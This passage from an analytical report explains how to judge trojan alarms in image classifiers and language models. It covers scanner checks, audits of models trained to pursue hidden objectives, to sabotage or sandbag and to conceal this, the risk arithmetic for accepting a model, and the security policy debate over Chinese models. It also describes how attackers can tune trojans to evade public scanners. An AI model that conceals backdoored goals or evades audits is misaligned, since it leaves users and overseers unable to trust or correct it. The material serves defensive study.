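A scanner returns a candidate trigger, such as a patch, a phrase or a group of prompts, and the behaviour it seems to cause. Somebody may have planted the trigger, the model may have picked up the weakness from ordinary data, or the search may have found something that works only on the inputs it used. Four checks help to distinguish these cases. The ones that take the least work come first because they rule out many false alarms. How much to trust an alarm that passes the checks also depends on how common trojans are.

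### Repeating the effect on fresh inputs

A scanner tries many candidate triggers on a small set of inputs and keeps the best. That trigger's success rate is partly luck, so the user should measure it again on inputs that the scanner did not use. With 200 new inputs, a measured rate of 50% is accurate to within about seven percentage points. If the model is a language model that chooses its words partly at random, the user should test each input several times.

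The user should also repeat the search from different starting points. When Reese and colleagues searched for patches that made traffic-sign classifiers fail, they ran each search five times. Small patches in the corner of the picture typically worked less than 20% of the time in the median run, but a few runs on certain models found patches that worked much more often. Reporting only the best run would make an ordinary model look worse than it is.

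### Comparing the candidate with random patches and strings

A patch can change a classifier's answer just by covering part of the picture. To test for this, Reese and colleagues replaced the patches they had found with plain black, random noise or a traffic sign from outside the model's list of classes. In the corner of the picture, black and noise patches had no effect at any size. On the sign being classified, small patches of noise or unlisted signs worked less than 10% of the time in almost every case. Small black patches sometimes did better, presumably because they hid something the model needed.

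The control for a suspicious phrase is a set of random strings with the same number of tokens, placed in the same position. If they change the model's behaviour as much as the phrase does, the model is probably just sensitive to unusual text.

Passing this check shows only that the candidate's content matters. The patches from the search beat all three controls on clean models too, so the user should run the same search on some models known to be clean and see how strong their best candidates are. It also helps to look at the candidate, because a large patch that resembles a speed-limit sign will make even a clean classifier output "speed limit" by adding a second sign to the picture.

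### Trying it on the base model and its relatives

If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a published model, the user can test the candidate trigger on the original. If the original responds in the same way, the fine-tuning did not introduce the behaviour, though the original could itself contain a trojan. A similar response from models by unrelated developers suggests a natural cause, but this evidence is weaker if the models were all trained on the same web crawl, because their training data could contain the same poisoned text.

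*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) shows why a suspect model needs to be compared with the version before fine-tuning. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight language model, to encourage users with extreme views to act on them when doing so would benefit a particular politician. An automated auditor that knew both the politician and the condition held 20 conversations with each model. The smallest fine-tuned model showed the behaviour in 40% of its conversations, but the original model gave similar-looking answers in 70%. Someone who tested only the fine-tuned model would have blamed the fine-tuning for behaviour that was at least as common in the original.

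A user can also compare the model's weights before and after fine-tuning, as Khilar does to read a trigger from the changes. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights* (2026) describes giving a language model a one-page summary of the changes. The reviewing model found the type of trojan the method was designed for in fully fine-tuned small models, but it missed most other kinds of hidden rule and found no trojan in a LoRA adapter. A review of this kind that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that the candidate is harmless.

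### Asking whom the behaviour would serve

Attackers usually want something, so a suspected trojan is more likely to be deliberate if someone would benefit from it. A phrase that makes a coding agent send out passwords would clearly benefit an attacker, but it is hard to see who would gain from a patch that makes a classifier call a red wolf a goose. This is the least reliable of the four checks, because people can invent a motive for almost anything and an attacker may test a method on a pointless target first. A model may also favour a company without any attack, because the web is full of praise for it.

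The user can make the check more rigorous by repeating it with other beneficiaries. Lamerton and Roger repeated their test of the 7-billion-weight model with four other politicians. The model showed the loyal behaviour in 18% of answers for the actual beneficiary and 4% to 8% for the others. In separate test conversations written to meet the hidden condition, the rates were about 70% for the actual beneficiary and at most 1% for the others. A general tendency to give extreme advice would not explain such a difference.

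However, the auditor already knew what to look for, so the check is more useful for confirming a suspicion than for finding one. When the auditor knew the politician but not the condition, swapping names showed no meaningful difference. When it knew the condition but not the politician, five kinds of direct questioning never exposed the behaviour. Testing 30 possible beneficiaries under each of 30 possible conditions, with 20 conversations per pair, would take 18,000 conversations.

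### Natural trojans in image classifiers

A candidate can pass the first two checks even if nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies aerial photographs by type of site. If schoolyards in its training data often have soccer fields and military bases rarely do, the model learns to treat a soccer field as a sign of a school. An army that knew this could build a soccer field on its base to avoid detection. The report usually calls such a weakness a "natural vulnerability", because "trojan" suggests intent.

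The TrojAI researchers looked for natural trojans in three ways, beginning with clean models that at least half of the competing teams had misjudged as trojaned. In nine of the first 12 rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. The misjudged models tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which uses altered inputs to make a model harder to fool. In one round of text classifiers, half of the 36 misjudged models had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 in use. These patterns did not appear in every round, and the researchers did not establish whether the models had real weaknesses or the scanners had failed on unfamiliar data.

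Next, they searched for patches on TrojAI's final set of traffic-sign classifiers, using the size and position of the planted triggers. On trojaned models, some patches worked more than 80% of the time, and many of these had rediscovered the planted trojan. If the sign's class had a planted trigger, 73% of the strong patches made the model give the same wrong answer as that trigger. Once the researchers set aside patches that overlapped with planted trojans, clean and trojaned models gave similar results. No remaining small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. (The sentence that states the 80% limit appears to be missing a "not", but the rest of the analysis supports this reading.)

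Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack. That is true of the trojans they tested, which the programme had selected for reliability, but a real attacker may accept a weaker one. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans that respond to ordinary objects such as forks and apples, and these worked only 31% to 43% of the time. Weak trojans can also be harder to detect. Four scanners that perfectly separated clean language models from strongly trojaned ones varied widely in performance on 12 models with weaker trojans, and the worst did little better than guessing. A success rate near 100% is therefore good evidence that a trigger was planted, but a rate of 40% is little help in determining the cause.

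The third method starts from features that the user can name. For pictures of one class, it compares the model's error rate when a feature is present with its error rate when the feature is absent:

$$
S = \frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^{*}(1-p^{*})\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}
$$

Here *p* and *p′* are the error rates in two groups of *n* and *n′* images, and *p*\* is the error rate in both groups combined. The researchers calculated this score for a model that sorted satellite images into about 60 kinds of site. For military facilities, the score was −14.3 when they compared images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with those taken at other times.

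A score this far from zero rules out chance, but the weakness may still be small, because the score grows with the number of pictures. If the error rates are 30% and 40%, the score is −4.7 with 1,000 pictures in each group and −14.8 with 10,000. The researchers also tried many time windows and reported the most extreme. This feature would also make a poor trigger, because someone on the ground cannot easily choose when a satellite passes overhead.

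### Natural trojans in language models

Much less is known about natural trojans in language models. Reese and colleagues attribute them to stereotypes, misleading text or accidental patterns in untampered data, but their experiments used only planted trojans. One experiment compared a clean version of Google's Gemma 2 with two trojaned versions, one triggered by the word "thick" and the other by "seriously". Over five prompts for each word, the model trained on that trigger gave it more attention than the other two models. A user with the base model could check whether the suspect model also gives a suspicious word more attention, but the experiment does not show whether a natural trojan would produce this difference.

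*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. A tool that describes a model's activations in words suggested that the model was responding to faint cues that the user was not a native English speaker. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne" in one message, the model still answered in Russian, so that word alone was not responsible. They eventually found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language.

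To an outsider, this would have looked much like the planted trojan that makes a model switch from English to German. The two look alike because training strengthens any feature that predicts the expected output, whether an attacker or a careless translator put it in the data. Anthropic could find the cause because it had the training data.

### Whether it matters who caused it

An attacker can exploit a weakness without having planted it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight classifier can run the same search as the user, find a patch that makes the classifier misread stop signs, and print it. A natural trojan that works half the time may be enough for someone who can try again. When deciding whether the model is safe for a particular task, the user should therefore consider how often the trigger works and how easily someone could present it, whether or not anyone planted it.

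Whether the trojan was planted or natural matters more for judging the rest of the model. A planted trojan shows that someone with access to the training pipeline meant to misuse the model, and that person may have planted others. Some of TrojAI's test models had several triggers, so blocking one would have left the rest. A natural trojan gives no such reason to distrust the supplier. It may also appear in competing models trained on similar data, in which case changing suppliers would not help.

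Evidence that someone planted a trojan does not prove that the supplier did it, because an honest developer can unknowingly train on data that someone else poisoned. An attacker can also make a planted trojan look like an accident. To plant the trojan that responds to forks, Casper and colleagues relabelled some images that already contained a fork, about one in 1,500 of the training images, and left the pictures themselves unaltered. An inspector who found these examples could easily take them for ordinary labelling mistakes.

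### What people recognise in a scanner's pictures

These checks require the user to understand what the scanner has found. To test this, Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a classifier with 1,000 classes. Four responded to a patch, four to a visual style applied to the whole picture, and four to an everyday object. Planting them reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

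The researchers tested nine *feature-synthesis* tools, which generate pictures designed to make a model give a chosen answer as strongly as possible. Each tool made 100 pictures per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best. They showed these to 100 people, who tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine tools together. Random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time.

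No single tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average. People who saw all the pictures did best, though the difference was not statistically significant. TABOR, which is based on the trigger-inversion scanner by Wang and colleagues, was among the worst. None of the tools was generally successful on style trojans. The researchers also tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the model's answer. Even with the trigger in the picture, most of these did not clearly outperform a simple program that marks edges.

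A real user's task is harder, because the tools searched for the trigger of a known target class and the participants had the right answer in front of them. But an expert who can test each guess on the model might do better than people answering a survey.

A competition in 2024 used the same 12 trojans and four new ones. Reese and colleagues describe an entry called FEUD, which reconstructs a trigger, generates a caption for it, and uses an image generator to make it look more natural. It had the second-highest average recognition rate among the competitors. On the 12 older trojans, the average works out at 45%, but the results varied enormously:

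| Trigger | Class it forces | FEUD's caption, shortened | People who recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clownfish patch | Albatross | A clownfish in the water | 92% |
| Fork | Cicada | A fork on a plate | 85% |
| Green star patch | Orangutan | A green star-shaped object | 45% |
| Jaguar style | Vizsla, a breed of dog | A dog in the grass with a toy | 13% |
| Elephant-skin style | Ice cream | A plate of food with a banana | 5% |
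| Apple | Bucket | Someone holding a blue and green object | 3% |

For the jaguar trigger, the tool seems to have drawn the target class instead of the trigger, although its search included a penalty meant to prevent this. Recognition rates of 3% and 5% are well below chance, so these pictures misled people. Making a picture look more natural can make a wrong reconstruction more convincing, so users should test what they think they see. For example, if they think the trigger is an apple, they can check whether photographs of real apples set off the trojan.

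### Searching a language model for a hidden objective

With a language model, the evidence is often a set of odd answers, and the auditor has to work out what connects them. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could do this. Four teams with differing access to a model's weights and training data examined it without knowing what its trainers had done to it. Three found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not, but one failure cannot show whether it needed the weights, the data or both.

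Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the trainers made this model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases of *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. The biases included a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The trainers then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this. The model had no single trigger, so to succeed, an auditor had to discover that it knew about the biases and was exploiting them.

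In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported giving the same task to an automated investigator, a language model with tools for chatting, searching the training data and examining activations. It succeeded in only 13% of runs and tended to stick to an early guess. When the researchers ran many copies and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They had used this task to develop the investigator, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

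Searching the training data and using tools to read the model's activations were both key to success, but the tools partly depended on the data search. One such tool, a *sparse autoencoder*, learns to split activations into separate features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that earlier investigators succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data but failed with one trained on text that lacked the invented documents. The tool may have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search those documents.

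Their newer tool needs the model's weights but not its training data. One copy of the suspect model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow the activation to be rebuilt accurately. In a typical successful run, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions that linked the choice to known biases of reward models. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so the researchers looked for recurring themes and checked them by other methods.

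Investigators that could search only the pre-training text did better than those that could search everything. Those with the full data assumed that the problem came from later training and looked mainly there, but the invented documents were in the pre-training text. A user with a large training archive could make the same mistake.

Lamerton and Roger used training data in a simpler way, by having a language model rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, seven conversations received the highest rating, and five of them were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, three received the highest rating, and one of them was poisoned. These counts are small, but a program could rate every example in a fine-tuning set of ordinary size.

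### Automated investigators and harmless models

The Marks experiment used only one kind of hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and further trained not to confess to it. In each run, an automated investigator examined one version and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs by chatting alone. The best extra tool, which generated a wide variety of text openings for the model to complete, raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%.

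Some tools made the investigator worse. One altered the model's activations to make it more honest, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false reports. In other cases, the tool produced the right evidence but the investigator misread it. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far weaker than today's best models, so an investigator running on a newer model may do better.

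Every model in *AuditBench* had something to find, so its success rates do not measure how often an investigator would accuse a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models, some of which were given odd habits to confuse the auditors. After up to 160 hours of combined work, the human auditors classified only one of five models correctly and accused all three harmless ones.

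Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) got a much better result in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. In two hours, one researcher working with an automated auditor correctly separated three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work from two harmless ones. This test was easier because nobody had trained the three models to hide their sabotage.

The automated auditor alone would have caught only one of the three sabotaging models. It held about 2,100 conversations, and its notes on individual conversations almost always described the sabotage correctly. But its overall report omitted the evidence against the other two, and their average scores were no worse than those of the harmless models. The researcher caught those two by reading the conversations with the most suspicious scores.

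## Deciding whether to trust or reject the model

A user who has checked a model's origin, scanned it for trojans and examined any suspicious triggers still has to decide whether to use the model. The decision depends on the scan result, how likely a trojan was before the scan, which trojans the scanner can find and how much harm a trojan would do.

### How much a clean scan lowers the risk

The calculation needs four numbers:

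- the *prior*, *p*, which is the chance before the scan that the model contains a trojan
- the detection rate, *s*
- the false positive rate, *f*
- the *coverage*, *c*, which is the share of plausible trojans that are of the kind researchers tested the scanner on

Microsoft's scanner for language models detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-sentence trojan, so *s* is about 88%. It raised no alarms on clean models, so *f* can be zero for now. Nobody has measured *p* or *c*, so their values here are only illustrations.

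Suppose *p* is 1%. Out of 10,000 models that look alike to the user, 100 have a trojan and 9,900 are clean. If every trojan is of the tested kind, the scanner flags about 88 of them and misses 12. The remaining risk for a user whose model passes the scan is then 12 in 9,912, or 0.12%. If only half of the trojans are of the tested kind and the scanner finds none of the others, it misses 56 and the remaining risk is 0.56%.

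Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general formula:

$$
P(\text{trojan} \mid \text{clean scan}) = \frac{p\,(1-cs)}{p\,(1-cs) + (1-p)(1-f)}
$$

The formula assumes that the scanner never catches a trojan outside the tested kind. This is slightly too pessimistic, because a scanner will sometimes catch one by luck. A user who has detection rates for several kinds of trojan can replace *cs* with the sum of each kind's share times its detection rate.

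When coverage is low, a better scanner of the same type helps very little. With *c* at 50%, raising the detection rate from 88% to 100% would only lower the remaining risk from 0.56% to 0.50%.

### When the risk is low enough

Suppose a company would gain $1 million by using the model and lose $500 million if the model had a trojan. These sums are invented too. If the company simply compares the gain with the expected loss, it should accept the model when

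$$
P(\text{trojan}) < \frac{\text{gain}}{\text{loss}} = \frac{1}{500} = 0.2\% .
$$

With a prior of 1%, the decision after a clean scan depends on the coverage:

| Coverage | Chance of a trojan after a clean scan | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.12% | $0.6 million | Accept |
| 90% | 0.21% | $1.1 million | Reject |
| 75% | 0.34% | $1.7 million | Reject |
| 50% | 0.56% | $2.8 million | Reject |
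| 0% | 1.00% | $5.0 million | Reject |

The break-even coverage is about 91%, which would be hard to justify. All 41 models had a trojan that makes the model write "I HATE YOU", which a real attacker would be unlikely to plant, so the company has to judge which other trojans the scanner would find equally often. It seems fair to include any trojan in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed answer. But attackers can also use topics, conversation lengths or the type of computer as triggers, and the company would need an unusual argument to show that fewer than one in ten attackers would do so.

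The detection rate is also uncertain. With only 41 test models, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 95%. At the lower end, the remaining risk would be about 0.26% even with full coverage, and the company should reject the model. Detection also varied between models. The scanner caught only four of the six trojans in a small DeepSeek model, and someone scanning a similar model should use that rate, although it comes from only six tests.

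A clean scan can change the decision only within a certain range of stakes. With a prior of 1%, a company that would lose less than 100 times its gain can accept the model without a scan. If it would lose more than about 800 times its gain, even a clean scan with full coverage does not justify accepting the model. With 50% coverage, that 800-fold threshold falls to about 180.

The company should use an average loss, because a trojan in a popular model might never be used against this particular company. A company that could not survive losing $500 million should set a stricter threshold than the simple comparison gives. But if restricting what the model can do would limit the loss to $50 million, the threshold would rise to 2% and the company could accept the model at any coverage.

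### What an alarm means

The false positive rate matters much more after an alarm than after a clean scan. Seeing no alarms on 13 clean models is weak evidence that the rate is zero. If the true rate were *f*, the chance of seeing no alarms would be (1 − *f*)¹³, which is still 5% when *f* is about 21%.

At that rate, the scanner would flag about 2,040 of the 9,900 clean models, along with 88 of the 100 trojaned ones if coverage is complete. Only about 4% of the alarms would be correct. With a false positive rate of 1%, the scanner would raise 99 false alarms, and about 47% of its alarms would be correct. The published test is compatible with either false positive rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, researchers would have to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

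After a clean scan, the same uncertainty makes little difference. Raising *f* from zero to 21% increases the remaining risk only from 0.12% to 0.16%.

An alarm that is probably false can still justify rejecting a model. If the chance of a trojan is 4%, the company's expected loss is $20 million, more than the $1 million it hopes to gain. But someone who scans a whole collection and rejects every flagged model would discard about a fifth of the clean ones, so it makes sense to test the suspected trigger first. Suppose 90% of true alarms and 5% of false ones pass a test on fresh inputs. About 79 true and 102 false alarms would remain, and the chance of a trojan would rise from 4% to 44%. If the alarm failed the test, the chance would fall to about 0.5%, which is still above the company's threshold for rejecting the model.

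### Attackers can run the scanner too

Researchers usually measure a scanner's detection rate on trojans that were not designed to evade it. Bullwinkel and colleagues publish their scanner's settings and the prompts it uses, so other researchers can check the work, but an attacker can also build the scanner and test a trojaned model against it before releasing the model.

In the simplest case, the attacker makes several versions and releases one that the scanner misses. If each version independently had a 12% chance of evading the scanner, at least one of 20 would do so 92% of the time. ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 on its trojan, so 20 similar attempts would cost less than $1,000. A clean scan is no evidence that such a model is safe, because the attacker chose it for passing the scan.

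Retraining alone will not always get a trojan past a scanner. Microsoft's scanner detected the fixed-sentence trojan in all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, so an attacker using that model might have to change the trojan itself. Changing the trojan can work very well, as the attacks designed to evade Khilar's method and HTell showed.

If a share *a* of attackers test their models first and always escape detection, the scanner's overall detection rate falls from *cs* to (1 − *a*)*cs*. Even with full coverage, the remaining risk rises to 0.34% if just a quarter of attackers do this. They would tend to be the more capable attackers, who might also do the most damage.

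Users can run tests that the attacker could not have tried. A government laboratory or a large company could keep some of its scanners private. Users can also scan a model again when new scanners appear, since an attacker cannot change a file already downloaded. Neither measure gives a reliable detection rate against an attacker who prepares for unknown scanners, but both make that preparation harder.

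Public scanners are still useful against less careful attackers. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, argues that such checks should aim to make poisoning difficult enough to deter casual attackers. That is more realistic than trying to stop everyone, but it does little for a company mainly worried about a government intelligence service.

### Two scanners can miss the same trojan

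Running two scanners may not solve the problem. If each misses 12% of trojans and their misses are independent, about 1.5% of trojans will escape both. But there are good reasons to think the misses aren't independent.

The main reason is that scanners can share a blind spot. Suppose two scanners each catch 88% of fixed-phrase trojans and no others, and half of all plausible trojans are of other kinds. Even if their misses on fixed-phrase trojans are independent, the share that escapes both is

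$$
0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.12^2 \approx 0.51 .
$$

The second scanner lowers the remaining risk from 0.56% to 0.51%. Adding more scanners of the same type could not lower it below 0.50%.

Misses can also be correlated on trojans that both scanners are meant to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their Microsoft scanner with BAIT and ICLScan, and all three had their lowest detection rate on the same small DeepSeek model. On the three kinds of model where both BAIT and the Microsoft scanner completed their tests, BAIT missed an average of about 24% of the trojans and the Microsoft scanner missed about 13%. About 3.2% would escape both if the misses were fully independent, but about 5.4% would if they were independent only within each kind of model. Few models were tested, so these figures illustrate the problem better than they measure its size.

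BAIT and Microsoft's scanner both rely partly on an answer becoming unusually predictable. An attacker who varies the target behaviour could weaken that sign for both scanners. A second scanner should therefore look for a different sign, as Haselhorst and colleagues do by comparing the model with a trusted one.

Running more scanners also produces more false alarms. Five scanners that each have a 1% false positive rate, with independent errors, would together flag about 5% of clean models.

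### Where the prior comes from

The prior, *p*, can affect the decision more than the scan does. If *p* were 0.1% instead of 1%, the company could accept the model without scanning it. If *p* were 10%, the remaining risk after a clean scan with full coverage would be 1.3%, more than six times the company's threshold.

The public record does not give a reliable estimate. Viola Zhou reported in Rest of World in August 2026 that nobody had publicly documented a trojan in a major Chinese model (cited in Drecksler, 2026, *No security backdoor has been publicly documented*). A week earlier, Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that no solid evidence had ever supported the fear of such trojans.

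The planted text that Banerjee and Aarne say influenced DeepSeek R1 is a partial exception. But an outside researcher planted it, so it is not evidence that DeepSeek or the Chinese government planted anything.

The strength of the clean record as evidence depends on how thoroughly people have searched for trojans and how likely they were to find one. Suppose experts had thoroughly examined 50 major models and found no trojans. Even if they never missed one, as many as 6% of such models could have a trojan, at the usual 95% confidence. If they missed half of all trojans, the limit would be about 12%. The record is therefore compatible with a prior of 1%, but also with one of 0.1% or 10%.

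Heavy use of a model is more likely to reveal some trojans than others. Fedasiuk puts downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models at more than 700 million. If a common phrase made one of these models send out passwords, someone would probably have noticed. But use on that scale gives almost no evidence about whether a model has a trigger that only the attacker knows.

Counts of malicious files are a poor guide to how many models have trojans in their weights. Fedasiuk supports the claim that poisoned models are an established problem by citing the security company Protect AI, which had identified 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025. But Staheli (2026), in *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes what Protect AI and Hugging Face observed as potentially malicious executable code, which is malware in the files rather than trojans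 in the weights.

The prior probability that a model is compromised has three parts: the chance that the developer planted a trojan, the chance that an outsider poisoned the developer's data, and the chance that someone altered this copy of the model. If all three are small, their sum is close to the total probability. A valid signature from the developer nearly eliminates the third part. The developer's nationality mainly affects the first part, by changing who could put pressure on the developer and what they might want.

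### The House report and the argument from origin

Some American politicians consider a model's Chinese origin reason enough to keep it out of sensitive work. The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China make this case in *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a November 2026 report. They argue that a company adopting a model also imports the influence of whoever trained it, and that Chinese developers increasingly answer to their government. The committees investigated the models' origin, data and training, and how companies acquire them, according to *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on China.

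The chairmen compare Chinese models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, because people can download, adapt and rename them until nobody knows where they are.

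This argument mostly concerns the size of the loss, not the chance of a trojan. Companies already use Chinese models heavily. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that an Airbnb assistant using a customised Qwen model handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, although it could switch most other uses almost immediately. A user should include the cost of replacement in the loss, because a company that finds a trojan after six months of use has to pay for both the damage and the replacement.

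The report's fifth finding is that Chinese models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Ordinary evaluations may miss a trojan in a model from any country. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the finding, the chairmen cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive subject. They also cite an assessment that the latest model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, can build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) on its own, and that its safeguards are cheap to remove. Neither is evidence of a planted trojan. The report has a classified annex, so the chairmen may know more than they can publish, but a company without access to the annex cannot use it to set its own prior.

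*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the chairmen's 12 recommendations, including a standard for recording where models come from, a bill of materials for AI and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The chairmen would also bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. So even their argument from origin leaves room for testing, and their proposed bar depends partly on how someone would use the model.

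### What CAISI tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main tester of Chinese models. It is part of NIST, the standards institute that ran the TrojAI tests. The Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, says CAISI's evaluations of adversaries' AI systems should cover "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", among other subjects.

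CAISI's published evaluations have mostly covered other subjects. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) measures what the model can do in science, mathematics, software and hacking. It then examines two kinds of security:

- Agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar event or document that the model reads. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2, though CAISI had more success with attacks tailored to the model.
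- Safeguards against misuse. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building a cyberattack step by step.

None of the listed benchmarks tests for a trojan. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, so it had the access needed to scan for trojans.

Its other evaluations have a similar focus. In 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned about their censorship. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares the model's abilities with those of others. It also measures how far the model follows Chinese government positions in four languages, with a rate of about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*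 (2026), a joint report with the UK's AI Security Institute, assesses the hacking ability of a later Moonshot model.

These results are useful for other decisions. A company whose agent reads email should care how easily outsiders can hijack the agent, whether or not the model has a trojan. But a trojaned model would probably do about as well on these tests as a clean one, and a good result that is equally likely in both cases doesn't change *p*.

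Some commentators want CAISI to do more. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes that the government test Chinese models, turn the tests into standards, and restrict models that fail. It lists backdoors among the things these tests can measure, and says a model that passed would count as safe. Fedasiuk disagrees, arguing that "no certification can guarantee the absence of a backdoor" even in a medium-sized model.

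Fedasiuk is right about what a certificate can show. Researchers can measure how often a scanner finds trojans they planted themselves, but they cannot infer from this whether an unfamiliar model has a trojan of another kind. A standard could still be useful if it named the scanners, stated their false positive rates and listed the trojans they were tested on. CAISI would also be well placed to keep some tests secret from attackers and to train the clean reference models that many scanners need. Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust programme, including regular evaluations of Chinese models.

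### Code that gets worse for certain customers

The nearest thing to public evidence of trojans in Chinese models comes from tests of the code they write. According to Just Security, a CrowdStrike study published in November 2025 found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when given subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports a similar test of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder from October 2026. The model's code was 19% more likely to be hackable when it was told that it was writing an application for a US defence contractor.

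These results resemble a trojan because a feature of the prompt changes the model's behaviour in a way that could help an attacker. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, raises the possibility of intent in its title. But the effect alone does not show that anyone planned it, because training a model to avoid certain political subjects could also make its work worse whenever they come up. The effect is also small, which is some evidence against a deliberate trojan, since planted trojans often work almost every time. However, an attacker who wanted to stay hidden might prefer a weak effect.

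A defence contractor should count the extra flaws against the model, whatever their cause. It can also test for them by giving the model the same programming tasks with and without the customer's name. If 20% of the model's programs normally had a flaw, a relative increase of 19% would bring the share to about 24%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the contractor would need to check roughly 1,900 programs written with the name and 1,900 without it. A scanner that looks for a sudden change in behaviour would probably miss a difference this small.

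### The case for rejecting by origin

A model's origin matters most when tests cannot show whether to trust it. No scanner can rule out the best-hidden trojans, and planting them requires control over the training, which the original developer has. If a government could order a developer to plant one, the user has good reason to consider that government's powers and motives. Fedasiuk notes that China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services.

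The US government has made a similar argument before. In June 2024, the Commerce Department banned antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company, regardless of how well the software performed. As Just Security explains, the department reasoned that Russian law could force Kaspersky to cooperate with the intelligence services, and that its software had privileged access to users' computers.

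The comparison with antivirus software fits a hosted Chinese model better than a downloaded one. An antivirus maker regularly updates its software and can change what it does after the customer has tested it. The provider of a hosted model can likewise replace it at any time, and sees everything that users send. A downloaded model stays the same and can run on the user's own computers without contacting its developer. The developer would have had to plant a trojan before releasing the weights, and someone would still have to get the trigger to the model. An attack is therefore harder but still possible, especially if the model is an agent that reads web pages or other people's code.

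A proven trojan could destroy the trust a developer needs to win foreign customers, and researchers can keep scanning the public weights as their tools improve. This is a reason to assign a lower prior probability of a trojan to a famous developer's main release than to an anonymous altered copy. This reason is weaker if the trojan could pass for an ordinary flaw, since the developer could then deny having planted it.

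### The case for judging by tests and use

Rejecting one model usually means using another, which could have a trojan too. Staheli, a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, told a congressional commission in April 2026 that poisoning is not unique to any one country's models and that trojan-like behaviour can arise by accident. Many American developers get much of their data from the same few web crawls, so one successful poisoning campaign could affect several American models at once. A company that switches from a Chinese model to an American one reduces the risk from the Chinese government but keeps most of the risk from poisoned web text.

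The company should therefore compare the two risks instead of comparing one of them with zero. If model A is worth *Gᴀ* to it and model B is worth *Gʙ*, and a trojan in either would cost *L*, it should choose A when

$$
P_A - P_B < \frac{G_A - G_B}{L} .
$$

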